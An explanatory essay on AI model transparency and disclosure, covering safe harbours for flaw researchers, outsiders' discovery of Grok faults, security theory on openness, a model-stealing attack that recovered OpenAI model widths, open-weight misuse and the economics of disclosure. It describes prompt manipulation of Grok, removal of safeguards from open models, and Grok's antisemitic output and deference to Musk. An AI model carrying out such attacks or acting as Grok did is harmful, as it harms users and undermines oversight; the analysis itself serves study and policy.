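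Researchers may also worry that the company will penalize them. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of leading developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited much of the testing that reveals flaws, such as attempts to get around safeguards. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning. Because it gave no refunds, such suspensions could cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

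OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had bug bounties by March 2024, but the legal protections that came with such programmes mainly covered traditional security faults, such as unauthorised access to an account. A researcher who got a model to produce hate speech was usually not protected. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so they could withdraw protection from someone whose findings embarrassed them.

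Longpre and colleagues propose that developers make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. A court, rather than the company, could then decide whether they had followed the rules. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work, and would provide an appeals process for suspensions made in error. A university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance, so that companies couldn't choose only friendly ones.

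The main difficulty is that a researcher and a criminal may type the same request. Longpre and colleagues answer that the legal protection would depend on what people did with their findings, so a criminal would gain nothing from claiming to be a researcher. This is more convincing for lawsuits, which are filed after people have acted, than for suspensions, which a company may need to impose within minutes. Approving researchers in advance would help with suspensions, but it would exclude people like Southen, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

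In response to a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover research on model flaws and academic work on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found the new wording somewhat ambiguous. This kind of commitment doesn't disclose a model's design, but it may expose more flaws than another system card chapter would, because it applies to anyone willing to test the model.

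### How many flaws disclosure has revealed

Nobody seems to have counted known AI flaws according to how outsiders found them. Grok offers a small sample, since many people watched it closely and could read at least part of its prompt for much of the time. Outsiders reported at least seven notable faults between December 2024 and January 2026:

| Fault | How outsiders found it |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions could manipulate answers (December 2024) | Testing, with some knowledge of the prompt |
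| Instruction to protect Musk and Trump (February 2025) | Reading the prompt |
| Posts on X could control replies (February 2025) | Testing |
| "White genocide" remarks (May 2025) | Ordinary use |
| Antisemitic remarks (July 2025) | Ordinary use |
| Searches for Musk's opinions (July 2025) | Ordinary use |
| Sexualised images (January 2026) | Ordinary use |

Only one of the seven was found mainly by reading the prompt. Rehberger's work on the first case also used the fact that the prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location, which an attacker could use to target particular people. Outsiders found the other five from Grok's behaviour alone. The sample is too small and unusual to give an industry-wide percentage, and a prompt is only one kind of design information. But the pattern fits the other cases, in which disclosure more often helped people explain a known fault than discover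 a new one. The main exception, LAION-5B, is a very serious one.

Selection effects make it hard to generalise from known flaws. Most of the testing that Longpre and colleagues knew of involved Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's models. Researchers could download Llama and test it without risking an account, while OpenAI's models were popular and the company often didn't enforce its rules strictly. Researchers will find more flaws in the models they study most, even if other models are worse. Grok's flaws were also unusually visible because it posts its replies in public, while most chatbot conversations are private.

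Fear of punishment also distorts the record. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers chose milder topics to avoid trouble, while others shared their results only with close contacts. Their account comes from informal discussions among people who had decided to do this research, so it leaves out anyone who was put off entirely and probably understates the problem.

The most important bias in counts of known flaws is that they understate the value of disclosure. If a flaw can be detected only from training data or other internal information, and the developer keeps that information secret, no count will include it. Nobody outside the companies knows how many closed datasets contain material like that in LAION-5B. These counts therefore make testing without internal information look more complete than it is.

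A better count would record what information each finder used, when the developer learned of the flaw and when it made a fix. Developers that run bug bounties presumably have much of this data already, and could publish totals without describing any flaw that is still exploitable.

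## How disclosure can help attackers, and what secrecy protects

Attackers can also read whatever a developer publishes to help researchers find flaws. They might use it to get a model's help with a crime, to steal the model or to tamper with its training. Developers therefore often cite security when they withhold design information, but security justifies withholding only some of it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

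Cryptographers have faced a similar question. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that an enemy should be able to steal the cipher system without causing trouble. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle. Security should depend only on keeping the key secret, and designers should assume that the enemy knows everything else. An army that loses a cipher machine then only has to issue new keys. If its security depended on keeping the machine's design secret, the army would have to design and distribute a new machine while the enemy read its messages.

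Petitcolas (2023) argues in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that every secret in any security system is a possible point of failure, so the system should have as few secrets as possible and its users should be able to replace them easily.

Designers who follow the principle assume that attackers know the design, but they don't have to publish it. Governments that accept the principle still keep some ciphers secret as an extra precaution. An AI developer that followed it would build safeguards that worked even against someone who had read a full description of them.

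Nobody knows how to build such safeguards reliably for a large AI model. A cipher's key separates the people who may read a message from everyone else. A chatbot has no equivalent, because it has to judge requests from strangers, and a toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question.

A model's weights are its most valuable secret, but unlike a cryptographic key, they can't be revoked if stolen. Training a replacement takes weeks or months, and the stolen copy still works afterwards.

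Flaws in a model are also hard to patch cleanly. A programmer can often fix a conventional program by rewriting the faulty lines, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, so there are usually no such lines to rewrite. The developer can train the model to refuse a harmful request or add a filter to catch it, but the same request in different words may still succeed, and the model may start refusing harmless questions. If an attacker learns exactly how a safeguard works, the developer may have no quick way to undo the damage.

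Kerckhoffs's principle is still a useful warning. Attackers can learn a lot about a filter by trial and error, so a filter that works only while its rules are secret probably won't work for long.

### Anderson's equivalence result

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson proved that, under ideal assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

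Suppose a program has many flaws, and someone trying random inputs comes across flaw *i* at an average rate of Eᵢ times per hour. The chance that testers have not found it after *t* hours is e^(−Eᵢt). Testers soon find the flaws with high rates, and the developer fixes them. Flaws with very low rates probably remain, but attackers rarely find them either. Most of the remaining danger comes from flaws with rates near 1/*t*, which testers would soon have found. If the program started with roughly equal numbers of flaws in each tenfold range of rates, attackers will find a flaw at a rate of about K/*t*, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing time therefore doubles the time an attacker needs to find one.

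Now suppose that keeping the design secret makes every flaw λ times harder to find. This divides the attackers' rate of success by λ. But if the defenders also have to work without the design, their *t* hours of testing achieve only as much as *t*/λ hours would with it, which multiplies the attackers' rate by λ. The two effects cancel:

(1/λ) × K/(*t*/λ) = K/*t*

In a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson set out the assumptions. The system must have many independent flaws, people must find them at random, and the developer must fix each one immediately. He did not conclude that openness makes no difference in practice. He compared his result to a theorem in economics that, under ideal conditions, all well-designed auctions raise the same amount on average. Governments have sold radio spectrum under slightly different rules and earned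 very different sums. Both theorems are useful mainly for identifying the conditions that matter.

A small example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose λ is 5 (the top of the range Anderson cites for mature software), K is 1, and defenders have tested a system for 10,000 hours. The table gives the average number of hours an attacker would then need to find a flaw.

| Situation | Design secret | Design public |
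|---|---|---|
| Ideal conditions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The developer's staff do all the testing and always know the design | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Publishing the design triples the amount of testing | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Nobody can fix the flaws, and finding one takes 20 hours with the design | 100 | 20 |

Secrecy helps most when the developer's own staff do all the testing, because they can use the design and attackers can't. This advantage shrinks as outsiders test too. If outsiders contribute another million hours of testing, an attacker needs about 1.05 million hours when the design is secret and 1.01 million when it is public, a difference of only 4%. Popular chatbots have more than enough users for that much testing, although most users aren't looking for flaws and may not report the ones they see.

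When nobody can fix a system's flaws, openness helps only attackers, however many defenders study the system. AI developers can fix some flaws in their models fully, some partly and some not at all, so how well a developer can repair its model matters more than how many people read its documentation.

### Conditions that favour attackers or defenders

A system with very many rare flaws favours attackers. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find by chance. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so has only a 0.1% chance of finding the one the attacker will use.

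Publishing the design makes matters worse in this case. If it makes every flaw five times easier to find, the attacker needs 200 hours instead of 1,000. The defender finds 5,000 flaws instead of 1,000, but 99.5% of the program's flaws remain. AI models may resemble this program, because people can word a harmful request in more ways than any tester can try.

The comparison is only partly fair to AI developers, because many successful wordings probably exploit the same weakness, and extra training against one might block thousands. However, shared weaknesses can also help attackers. Anderson describes the special processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs. For about 20 years, few people outside the payments industry took any interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.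 Secrecy had protected the processors, but it had also kept away people who might have found their flaws before banks depended on them. AI models share weaknesses too, since attacks that researchers develop on open-weight models sometimes work on closed ones.

Slow repairs favour attackers as well. IBM used to fix flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them, according to a study Anderson cites. Customers can also be slow to install fixes. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that publishing and fixing flaws might do more harm than good if a program has many unrelated flaws, because fixing one barely improves the program, while anyone who hasn't installed the fix becomes an easy target. Some economists disagreed and wanted either faster disclosure or greater liability for vendors.

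Rescorla's objection applies very differently to closed and open-weight models. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can update it for every user at once. A developer that finds a flaw in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it, and an attacker has good reason to keep using the flawed one.

Vendors' incentives are a strong argument for disclosure. Anderson's team found that security vendors often kept quiet about flaws and fixed them only when forced to, for example by television coverage. A fix could contradict the company's earlier claims or what a manager had told the boss. This suggests that outsiders need the threat of publication to get flaws fixed at all. Johann Rehberger ran into the same problem when xAI closed his reports about Grok.

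Anderson adds that hostile testers, including competitors and research students looking for glory, are often much better at finding flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor. A developer that relies on its own staff and contractors may therefore overestimate how secure its model is. It can get hostile testers by giving outsiders access and a safe harbour, without publishing the design.

### Who could use the information, and who has it already

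*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a more direct way to judge a particular disclosure. The relevant factors are whether attackers would have obtained the information anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders have a fix that enough people will adopt. The framework was written for the publication of AI research, but it works equally well for design information.

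Attackers may already have the information, or be able to work it out or get it elsewhere. If so, secrecy keeps it only from defenders. Attackers also need the skill, computing power and data to use what they learn. A government intelligence service may be able to use a technical paper but could probably have discovered its contents itself, while an ordinary fraudster may be unable to use it at all. Publication adds most to the danger from people in between, who can apply an idea they couldn't have come up with.

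The size of that middle group depends on the form of the information. An idea for a training method helps only people who can build on it. Working code helps the larger number who can run it, and trained weights help anyone with suitable hardware. AI coding agents have probably enlarged the middle group since 2020, because they can turn a published method into working code for someone who couldn't have written it.

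Disclosing a flaw helps defenders less when the flaw is hard to fix, as is often the case with AI. When a researcher reports a flaw in a web browser, the vendor can repair the browser. Misuse of AI often exploits people and institutions instead. If criminals can imitate a relative's voice, for example, families and banks have to change how they check who is calling, and no company can make that change for them with a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing software flaws often helps defenders, but warn AI researchers not to assume the same about their own field.

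The framework doesn't assign weights to its factors, and nobody has good measurements of any of them. It is most useful for exposing weak arguments. If a developer cites "security" but doesn't identify an attacker who lacks the information, could use it, and would be hard to stop, it has not yet given a reason for secrecy.

### How long secrets last

Secrecy has little value if attackers can cheaply recover what a company withholds. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that this is sometimes possible. Using only the access that any paying customer had, they recovered the widths of five OpenAI models, figures that OpenAI had never confirmed. Width is the number of values a model uses internally to represent each token, and it often indicates the model's total size.

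| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023 version) | Withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right. The researchers also recovered the final-layer weights of ada for $4 and babbage for $12, almost perfectly apart from a mathematical ambiguity that they could not remove. They estimated that doing the same for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $8,000, but they did not try because they wanted to keep its weights secure.

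These results are strong evidence that a basic fact about architecture can be a poorly protected secret, but much weaker evidence that attackers could steal a whole model this way. The team recovered only one of the model's many layers, saw no obvious way to extend the method to the others, and knew of no immediate practical use for that layer. The sums are also small only because the researchers had already done the difficult work of inventing the method.

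Before publishing, Carlini and colleagues warned every company they knew to be vulnerable. Google and OpenAI then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The simplest defence was to remove a feature, but this also took it away from customers who used it for legitimate purposes. Another proposed defence would make a model look wider than it is, so even an outsider who measured carefully could get the width wrong.

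A separate team discovered the same weakness at about the same time, which supports the researchers' argument that malicious people could have found it even if nobody had published it. Disclosure led to defences in this case, and silence would have protected only companies that attackers had not yet thought to test.

Secrecy about a model's abilities may also be short-lived. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models could handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models could. Epoch AI's broader measure of capability gives an average gap of about four months. If a company keeps a model closed because its abilities are dangerous, anyone may be able to download a model with similar abilities within half a year.

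This is only indirect evidence about design secrets, because other developers may reach the same level of ability without learning how the first company did it. Closed models also have a larger lead than the average in some areas, such as professional knowledge work. Even four months can be valuable if defenders use the time well, for instance to repair software that a new model can attack, but otherwise secrecy only postpones the problem.

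### What open weights give an attacker

An attacker can misuse a closed model only through the developer's servers, where the developer can block requests, keep records and close the account. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights avoids all these controls and can make as many attempts as their hardware allows.

Kale and colleagues describe the consequences for child safety, where misuse of open models is well documented. Providers can't moderate what people generate on their own machines. Users can disable the filters that come with a model and easily reverse training meant to make it refuse. Offenders have adapted open image generators to produce abuse material, including images of specific real victims.

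Kale and colleagues cite figures showing that the main US reporting centre received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023 and 2024. These figures show how serious the problem has become, but not how much of it is due to open weights, because they don't separate open models from closed ones. They are also counts of reports rather than of offenders or separate images, and may partly reflect better detection.

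The extra danger from a new release depends on what people can already download. An image generator that is no better than existing ones gives offenders little they didn't have, but the first open model with a new dangerous ability could give them a great deal. To assess the extra danger, a developer therefore has to compare its model's test results with those of the best open models at the time.

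The largest models need expensive servers, which limits some attackers, but attackers can rent machines, and smaller models have become much more capable. Defenders can study and repair an open model, but this does little against deliberate misuse, because the person causing the harm controls the model.

### Which information is most dangerous to publish

These considerations give a rough order for the main kinds of design information, from least to most dangerous to disclose. The order is a matter of judgement because nobody has measured these risks directly.

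| Information | Risk | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, energy use and cost | Low | Almost nothing beyond a rough idea of the model's scale |
| Names of data sources | Low | A hint about where to plant misleading material for future training |
| Size and architecture | Low to moderate | A little help with technical attacks |
| Training methods | Varies | Little from common methods, much from a new way to produce a dangerous ability |
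| The training data itself | Varies | Any private, illegal or hazardous material it contains |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Moderate | Knowledge of which model to misuse, and for what |
| Flaws that the developer hasn't fixed | High until fixed | A working attack |
| Exact details of safeguards | High | A way to practise avoiding detection |
| Weights of a highly capable model | Highest | Permanent, private control of the model |

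The security argument for withholding training compute is very weak. An attacker can't use the number of calculations in a training run to mount an attack, and people who follow the industry can already estimate it roughly. A company may have commercial reasons to keep the figure from rivals. The same is largely true of architecture, though Carlini and colleagues say that knowing a model's last layer makes the model "slightly" less of a black box, and that this might help with future attacks.

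Several of the items that developers disclose least are among the least dangerous to disclose. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, more companies released their weights than published their training compute. If security were the main reason for secrecy, developers would publish compute figures more readily than weights.

The risk of disclosing some items depends on the model. Releasing the weights of Olmo 3 poses much less risk than releasing those of a leading closed model, because people can already download models at least as capable as Olmo 3. A list of data sources is usually harmless, but it could help an attacker if the developer regularly collects new data from a site that anyone can edit.

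"Details of safeguards" is too broad a category for a company to withhold as a whole. An attacker could benefit from knowing a filter's exact rules, or the score at which it blocks a request. Knowing that the filter exists, what kinds of harm it covers and how often it fails in tests would help an attacker much less, and customers need that information to decide whether the product is safe enough.

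Protection against model theft is a good test of this distinction because secrecy seems easiest to defend there. Even so, eight of the 13 companies in the index describe their protections. Wan and colleagues acknowledge the common fear that publishing security practices will weaken them, but believe a company can give the detail they ask for with "minimal, if any, loss to security". They point out that Anthropic and Google both give this information, though they cite security when withholding other information.

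This is the researchers' opinion, and they did not test whether the published descriptions help thieves. The companies' behaviour is better evidence. They would lose a great deal if someone stole their weights, so they would be unlikely to publish a description they thought made theft easier. However, the companies may have satisfied the indicator with general statements that reveal little to outsiders about how well the weights are protected.

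### Confidential, redacted and delayed disclosure

Between full disclosure and secrecy, developers can share design information in stages or only with selected people. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss both options for releasing research.

Confidential disclosure suits details that would help attackers but need checking by a competent outsider. Kale and colleagues note that developers usually describe their safeguards only in general terms, while offenders cooperate to get around them. They want governments to let approved institutions securely test models for abuse that ordinary researchers can't legally investigate. Such an institution could see exactly how a filter works without the developer publishing the details.

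A developer that shares information confidentially has to keep the number of recipients small, because each one could leak it or have it stolen. This limits the range of expertise the developer can draw on. Confidential checks inform the public only if the recipients are independent and free to publish a general conclusion.

Redaction lets a developer publish most of a document and remove the dangerous parts. It works best when readers can see what is missing and why. Carlini and colleagues withheld two widths from their table of results, marked the gaps, and explained that OpenAI had asked them not to publish the numbers. Readers still learned that the attack had worked and how much it cost, enough to show other companies that they needed to act.

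Redaction can be misused because the company usually decides what to remove, and it may cite security to hide facts that are merely embarrassing or commercially valuable. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's assessment partly because the evidence could help other developers move faster. Developers could reduce this problem by labelling each redaction as security, privacy or commercial, and an auditor who had seen the full document could then check the labels.

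Delaying publication is most useful when something will change in the meantime, as when a researcher gives a developer time to repair a flaw. The deadline matters too. Anderson describes one vendor that spent an entire nine-month notice period arguing over which department was to blame, and without a deadline it could have continued indefinitely.

Releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, gives people time to study a smaller version or prepare defences before the full weights appear. It also lets the developer stop if early signs are bad. But a release cannot be undone, so a delay reduces the danger of open weights only if defenders use the time, or if similar models become available in the meantime.

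A developer could promise to publish facts such as a model's size and architecture when it retires the model. OpenAI has accepted the reasoning behind such a promise. It let Carlini and colleagues publish the widths of ada, babbage and babbage-002 because it had withdrawn those models and disclosure could no longer do harm, while the figures for GPT-3.5 stayed secret. Leading developers now replace their models so often that outsiders might have to wait only a year or two. Disclosure would then come too late for someone choosing a product, but it would still be useful to researchers who study how AI has developed or want to check their earlier estimates.

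## Why competing firms publish or withhold

Most developers don't disclose their training compute, and their main reasons are probably commercial, since security is a poor explanation. Economists have studied why sellers withhold information in markets from health insurance to salad dressing. Their best-known result is that nearly every seller would disclose under ideal conditions.

### Why silence should unravel

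In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller who can prove the quality of a product at no cost will do so. Buyers assume the worst about a silent seller, because one with good news would have shared it. Smith illustrates this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 tell employers, employers expect an average of 2.9 from the rest, so every silent student above 2.9 does better by speaking up. Once they do, the expected average of the silent students falls to 2.45, and more of them speak. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only students at the very bottom have nothing to gain by speaking up.

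Developers disclose far less than they would if AI worked this way. In that case, every developer except the worst would already publish, and nobody would need voluntary commitments.

### What a cost of publishing changes

Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure. Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, buyers pay each firm the quality they expect, and publishing costs a firm *c*. If all firms below some threshold *T* stay silent, buyers pay them the average of that group, *T*/2. A firm exactly at the threshold earns the same either way:

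*T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*

| Cost of publishing | Firms that stay silent | Price a silent firm gets | Average spent on publishing, across all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.50 | 0 |

If publishing costs 0.1, for example, a firm of quality 0.2 that publishes gets 0.2 and keeps 0.1, the same as it would earn by staying silent. As the cost rises, better firms join the silent group, so buyers have less reason to distrust silence.

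Buyers pay 0.5 on average whether or not firms publish. Smith points out that firms that don't yet know their own quality would therefore prefer to commit to never disclosing. The public may still benefit from disclosure if a firm loses because rivals learn from it, since those rivals and their customers may gain. But if the cost is staff time, no one gains from it, and Jovanovic showed that forcing firms to publish would then be wasteful.

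A common criticism of this model is that it assumes publishing costs every firm the same. The leading AI developers probably have the most worth copying, so publishing would cost them more. Suppose it costs the best fifth of firms 0.6 and everyone else 0.1. In one possible outcome, only firms with quality between about 0.54 and 0.8 publish. The best firms stay silent along with the worst, and buyers, who can't tell them apart, pay them all 0.44. In another, every firm above 0.2 publishes, because buyers would pay silent firms so little that even the best firms do better by publishing. Which outcome occurs depends on what buyers expect.

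The first outcome resembles the AI industry, where IBM and Writer disclose far more about design than the developers of the most capable models. The resemblance is limited because customers can try a leading AI model themselves and don't have to judge it by its documentation. A developer with a strong reputation therefore loses less by staying silent than it would in the theoretical model.

Firms also have to consider how rivals will react to news. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages rivals, such as a firm's technical progress, from good news that encourages them, such as strong demand for a product they could also sell. Firms have an incentive to publish the first kind and may hide the second. A high benchmark score shows that a developer is ahead without showing rivals how to catch up, whereas a training recipe does show them how. Nearly all the companies in the transparency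 index published capability tests, which is consistent with this incentive.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the unravelling argument, including that disclosure is free, that quality falls on a single scale, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Several of the eight are doubtful for AI.

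Buyers often don't assume the worst when a seller withholds information, even about simple products. Before a US labelling law took effect, many makers of higher-fat salad dressings didn't disclose the fat content. The dressings with the most fat lost significant sales once disclosure became mandatory, so shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst before. Many buyers also ignore information that sellers publish. Dranove and Jin cite an estimate that published ratings of health plans led only 0.7% of retired US federal employees to change their choice of plan. People choosing a chatbot are probably even less likely to compare the mix of languages in each model's training data.

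Buyers also need some way to verify what a seller discloses. One study found that websites certified by TRUSTe, which issued trust certificates without much checking, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. Outsiders can check a description of an open-weight model's architecture against the weights, but they usually can't check a description of secret training data. A careful developer therefore gains little from describing its training data honestly, because a careless one can publish an equally reassuring description.

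Unravelling can also fail when buyers don't know whether the seller has the information, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half of all firms have never measured their quality and so can't prove it. If a firm that got bad results stays silent, buyers can't tell it apart from those firms. With quality again spread evenly from 0 to 1, informed firms below about 0.41 stay silent even if publishing is free, and about 71% of all firms publish nothing. This may help explain why no company in the index adequately disclosed train-test overlap, because outsiders can't tell whether a silent developer found a lot of overlap or never looked.

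AI models can be judged on many qualities, so a developer can disclose only the flattering ones. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost. A wary customer would wonder which other charts the salesman left in the office. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and buyers want different things, even a high-quality firm may stay silent when disclosure costs nothing, because better-informed buyers may switch more readily between products, which pushes prices down.

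Competition can discourage disclosure even when rivals have nothing to copy. The best evidence Dranove and Jin describe comes from US health maintenance organisations (HMOs), a type of health insurer. Only about half of them voluntarily disclosed their quality through a national body. Some had sent in their data but asked the body not to publish it under their names, so cost was not the main obstacle. The first HMOs to disclose tended to be in highly competitive markets, but the average rate of disclosure was lower in those markets. This suggests that some firms disclose to stand out, and their rivals then have less reason to follow. AI developers also risk being imitated, so competition may discourage them more than it did the HMOs.

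### Safety findings as a public good

A published safety finding is a public good, since any developer can use it without leaving less for others. Firms tend to supply too few public goods because they pay the full cost and get only part of the benefit.

Suppose two developers have each found a way to block a dangerous kind of attack. Each publication is worth 2 to both firms. The rival gets a better safeguard, and the publisher is less likely to suffer from a scandal at the rival that frightens customers away from AI in general. But publishing costs 3, mainly because it reveals something about how the firm trains its models. These invented numbers give the following payoffs for one firm:

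| | Rival publishes | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm publishes | 1 | −1 |
| Firm withholds | 2 | 0 |

The firm is better off by 1 if it withholds, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both withhold and gain nothing, though each would have gained 1 if both had published. The forgone gains grow with the number of firms. With five developers, a firm that published alone would be 1 worse off, while the other four would be better off by 8 in total.

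Firms that expect to face this choice repeatedly can do better. Each could publish as long as the other does, and stop for good if the other withholds. A firm that withholds then gains 2 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps publishing gains 1 each round. Publishing is worthwhile if there is at least an even chance of another round. But each firm must notice when the other withholds, which is difficult because neither knows what the other has found. A firm that expects to win the race soon also has less reason to care about later rounds.

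Reducing what a firm loses by publishing is a more reliable solution. A developer might do this by describing a safeguard's purpose and test results but leaving out the training details. If the loss fell below 2, each firm would publish regardless of what its rival did. A penalty of more than 1 for withholding would have the same effect.

The game includes only benefits to developers. Much of the value of design information goes to customers, researchers and people whose work is in the training data, so two firms that cooperated perfectly might still publish less than the public would want.

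### When knowing about rivals makes a race riskier

Some information could make everyone less safe by changing how firms compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so it can move ahead by cutting precautions. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. Enmity (*e*) measures how much teams mind losing, from 0 (a team doesn't care who succeeds) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

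In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by ε*se*/µ. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins. Since the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, this lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

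If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader needs only enough speed to discourage the team in second place. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Disaster is therefore more likely in a close race. With *e* at 1, the chance of disaster is 20% for a lead of 0.8 and 60% for a lead of 0.4.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these overall chances of disaster:

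| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in all three races, but it isn't realistic, because developers test their own models and can test their rivals' models once those are on sale. The practical choice is between the last two columns. Openness increases the danger in the first race, reduces it in the second and barely changes it in the third. Going from two teams to five adds far more risk than sharing information does.

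The danger shown in the model applies to sharing information about capability, such as test scores for an unreleased model or figures on how fast a company's research is moving, but not to sharing safety methods, which a rival could use to reduce its own risk. Design information is harder to classify. A published training method might help the second team catch up, and a smaller lead gives the leader a reason to cut precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues also suggest sharing discoveries to reduce enmity, and note that secrecy can prevent the trust that agreements depend on. In their model, the effects of a smaller lead and lower enmity can cancel out. If sharing halved a lead of 0.8 and halved enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster would stay at 20%.

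The modeled race happens once, has one winner, and includes no regulators or customers who might punish a reckless team, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model gives a reason to treat news about progress differently from news about safety, but nobody can use it to calculate how much a real developer should disclose.

### What publishing costs and what it earns

Developers mention imitation more than any other drawback of publishing. Wan and colleagues found that for 27 of the 100 indicators in the index, Anthropic said it withheld information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". This explanation is more convincing for a detailed training recipe, from which a rival could learn a lot, than for a data centre's water use, from which a rival could learn very little.

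Developers also withhold information to reduce the risk of lawsuits from copyright holders and from customers harmed by a model. They are more willing to publish documents that protect them. All the developers in the index publish their terms of use, which Wan and colleagues note can help a developer defend itself in court.

Publishing also takes staff time and sets a precedent. Dranove and Jin describe a theory that a firm with good results may withhold them because it fears having to disclose worse ones later. Similarly, a developer that reports a small model's energy use may expect awkward questions if it stops reporting when the figure grows.

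The rewards are harder to measure. The most obvious is winning business customers, who take on some of a model's risks when they build products on it. IBM advertises its Granite models by saying that businesses need AI they can trust, and contrasts them with models trained on pirated data. Salesforce also sells to businesses, and its chief ethics officer argues in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (Goldman, 2026) that reporting under the G7's voluntary framework is good for business. She has an interest in saying so, but her view shows that some companies see disclosure as a selling point.

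Investors may reward disclosure too. According to Dranove and Jin, firms in industries that depend more on outside finance disclose more financial information, and those that expand their disclosure can raise money more cheaply. AI developers need a lot of outside money, but investors can ask for design details in private.

Publishing can also help a developer recruit. Many researchers want colleagues elsewhere to read and cite their work, and may avoid an employer that keeps everything secret. A respected paper improves the standing of its authors and the company. These are plausible reasons to publish research, but a company can get these benefits from a paper on one technique without revealing how it built its flagship model.

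Releasing a model's weights also benefits its developer if many people build on the model, because they create tools for it, find its faults and may pay the developer for hosting or support. The developer can get most of these benefits without publishing its training data.

### Do firms that sell to businesses disclose more?

If customers' demands encourage disclosure, firms with well-informed business customers should publish more. Wan and colleagues tested this by sorting the companies in the index by how they sell their models. They classified a company as selling to businesses if it had its own programming interface but no consumer app in Google's app store, as selling to consumers if it had only an app, and as mixed if it had both.

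| Business model | Companies and total scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Amazon 39 | 68.0 |
| Mixed | Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, xAI 14 | 30.3 |
| Consumers | Meta 31, Midjourney 14 | 22.5 |

Firms that sell to businesses scored more than twice as high as mixed firms, and about five times as high on the indicators for data, compute and training methods. The theory predicts this, but the comparison includes only four firms that sell to businesses and seven mixed firms.

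Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation. Only three of the 330 ways to pick four of these 11 firms give an average of 68 or more. The greater problem is that the two groups differ in other ways. All four business-focused firms wrote their own reports for the index, which tends to raise a company's score, while only two of the mixed firms did. Those two, Google and OpenAI, averaged 38. Comparing the business-focused firms with only these two is fairer, and it reduces the gap from about 38 points to 30.

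Amazon, the most informative case, sells its models to businesses and wrote its own report, but it scored 39, between OpenAI and Google. The three high scorers also have less to lose from imitation. The index covers too few firms to separate the effect of having business customers from that of having fewer valuable secrets.

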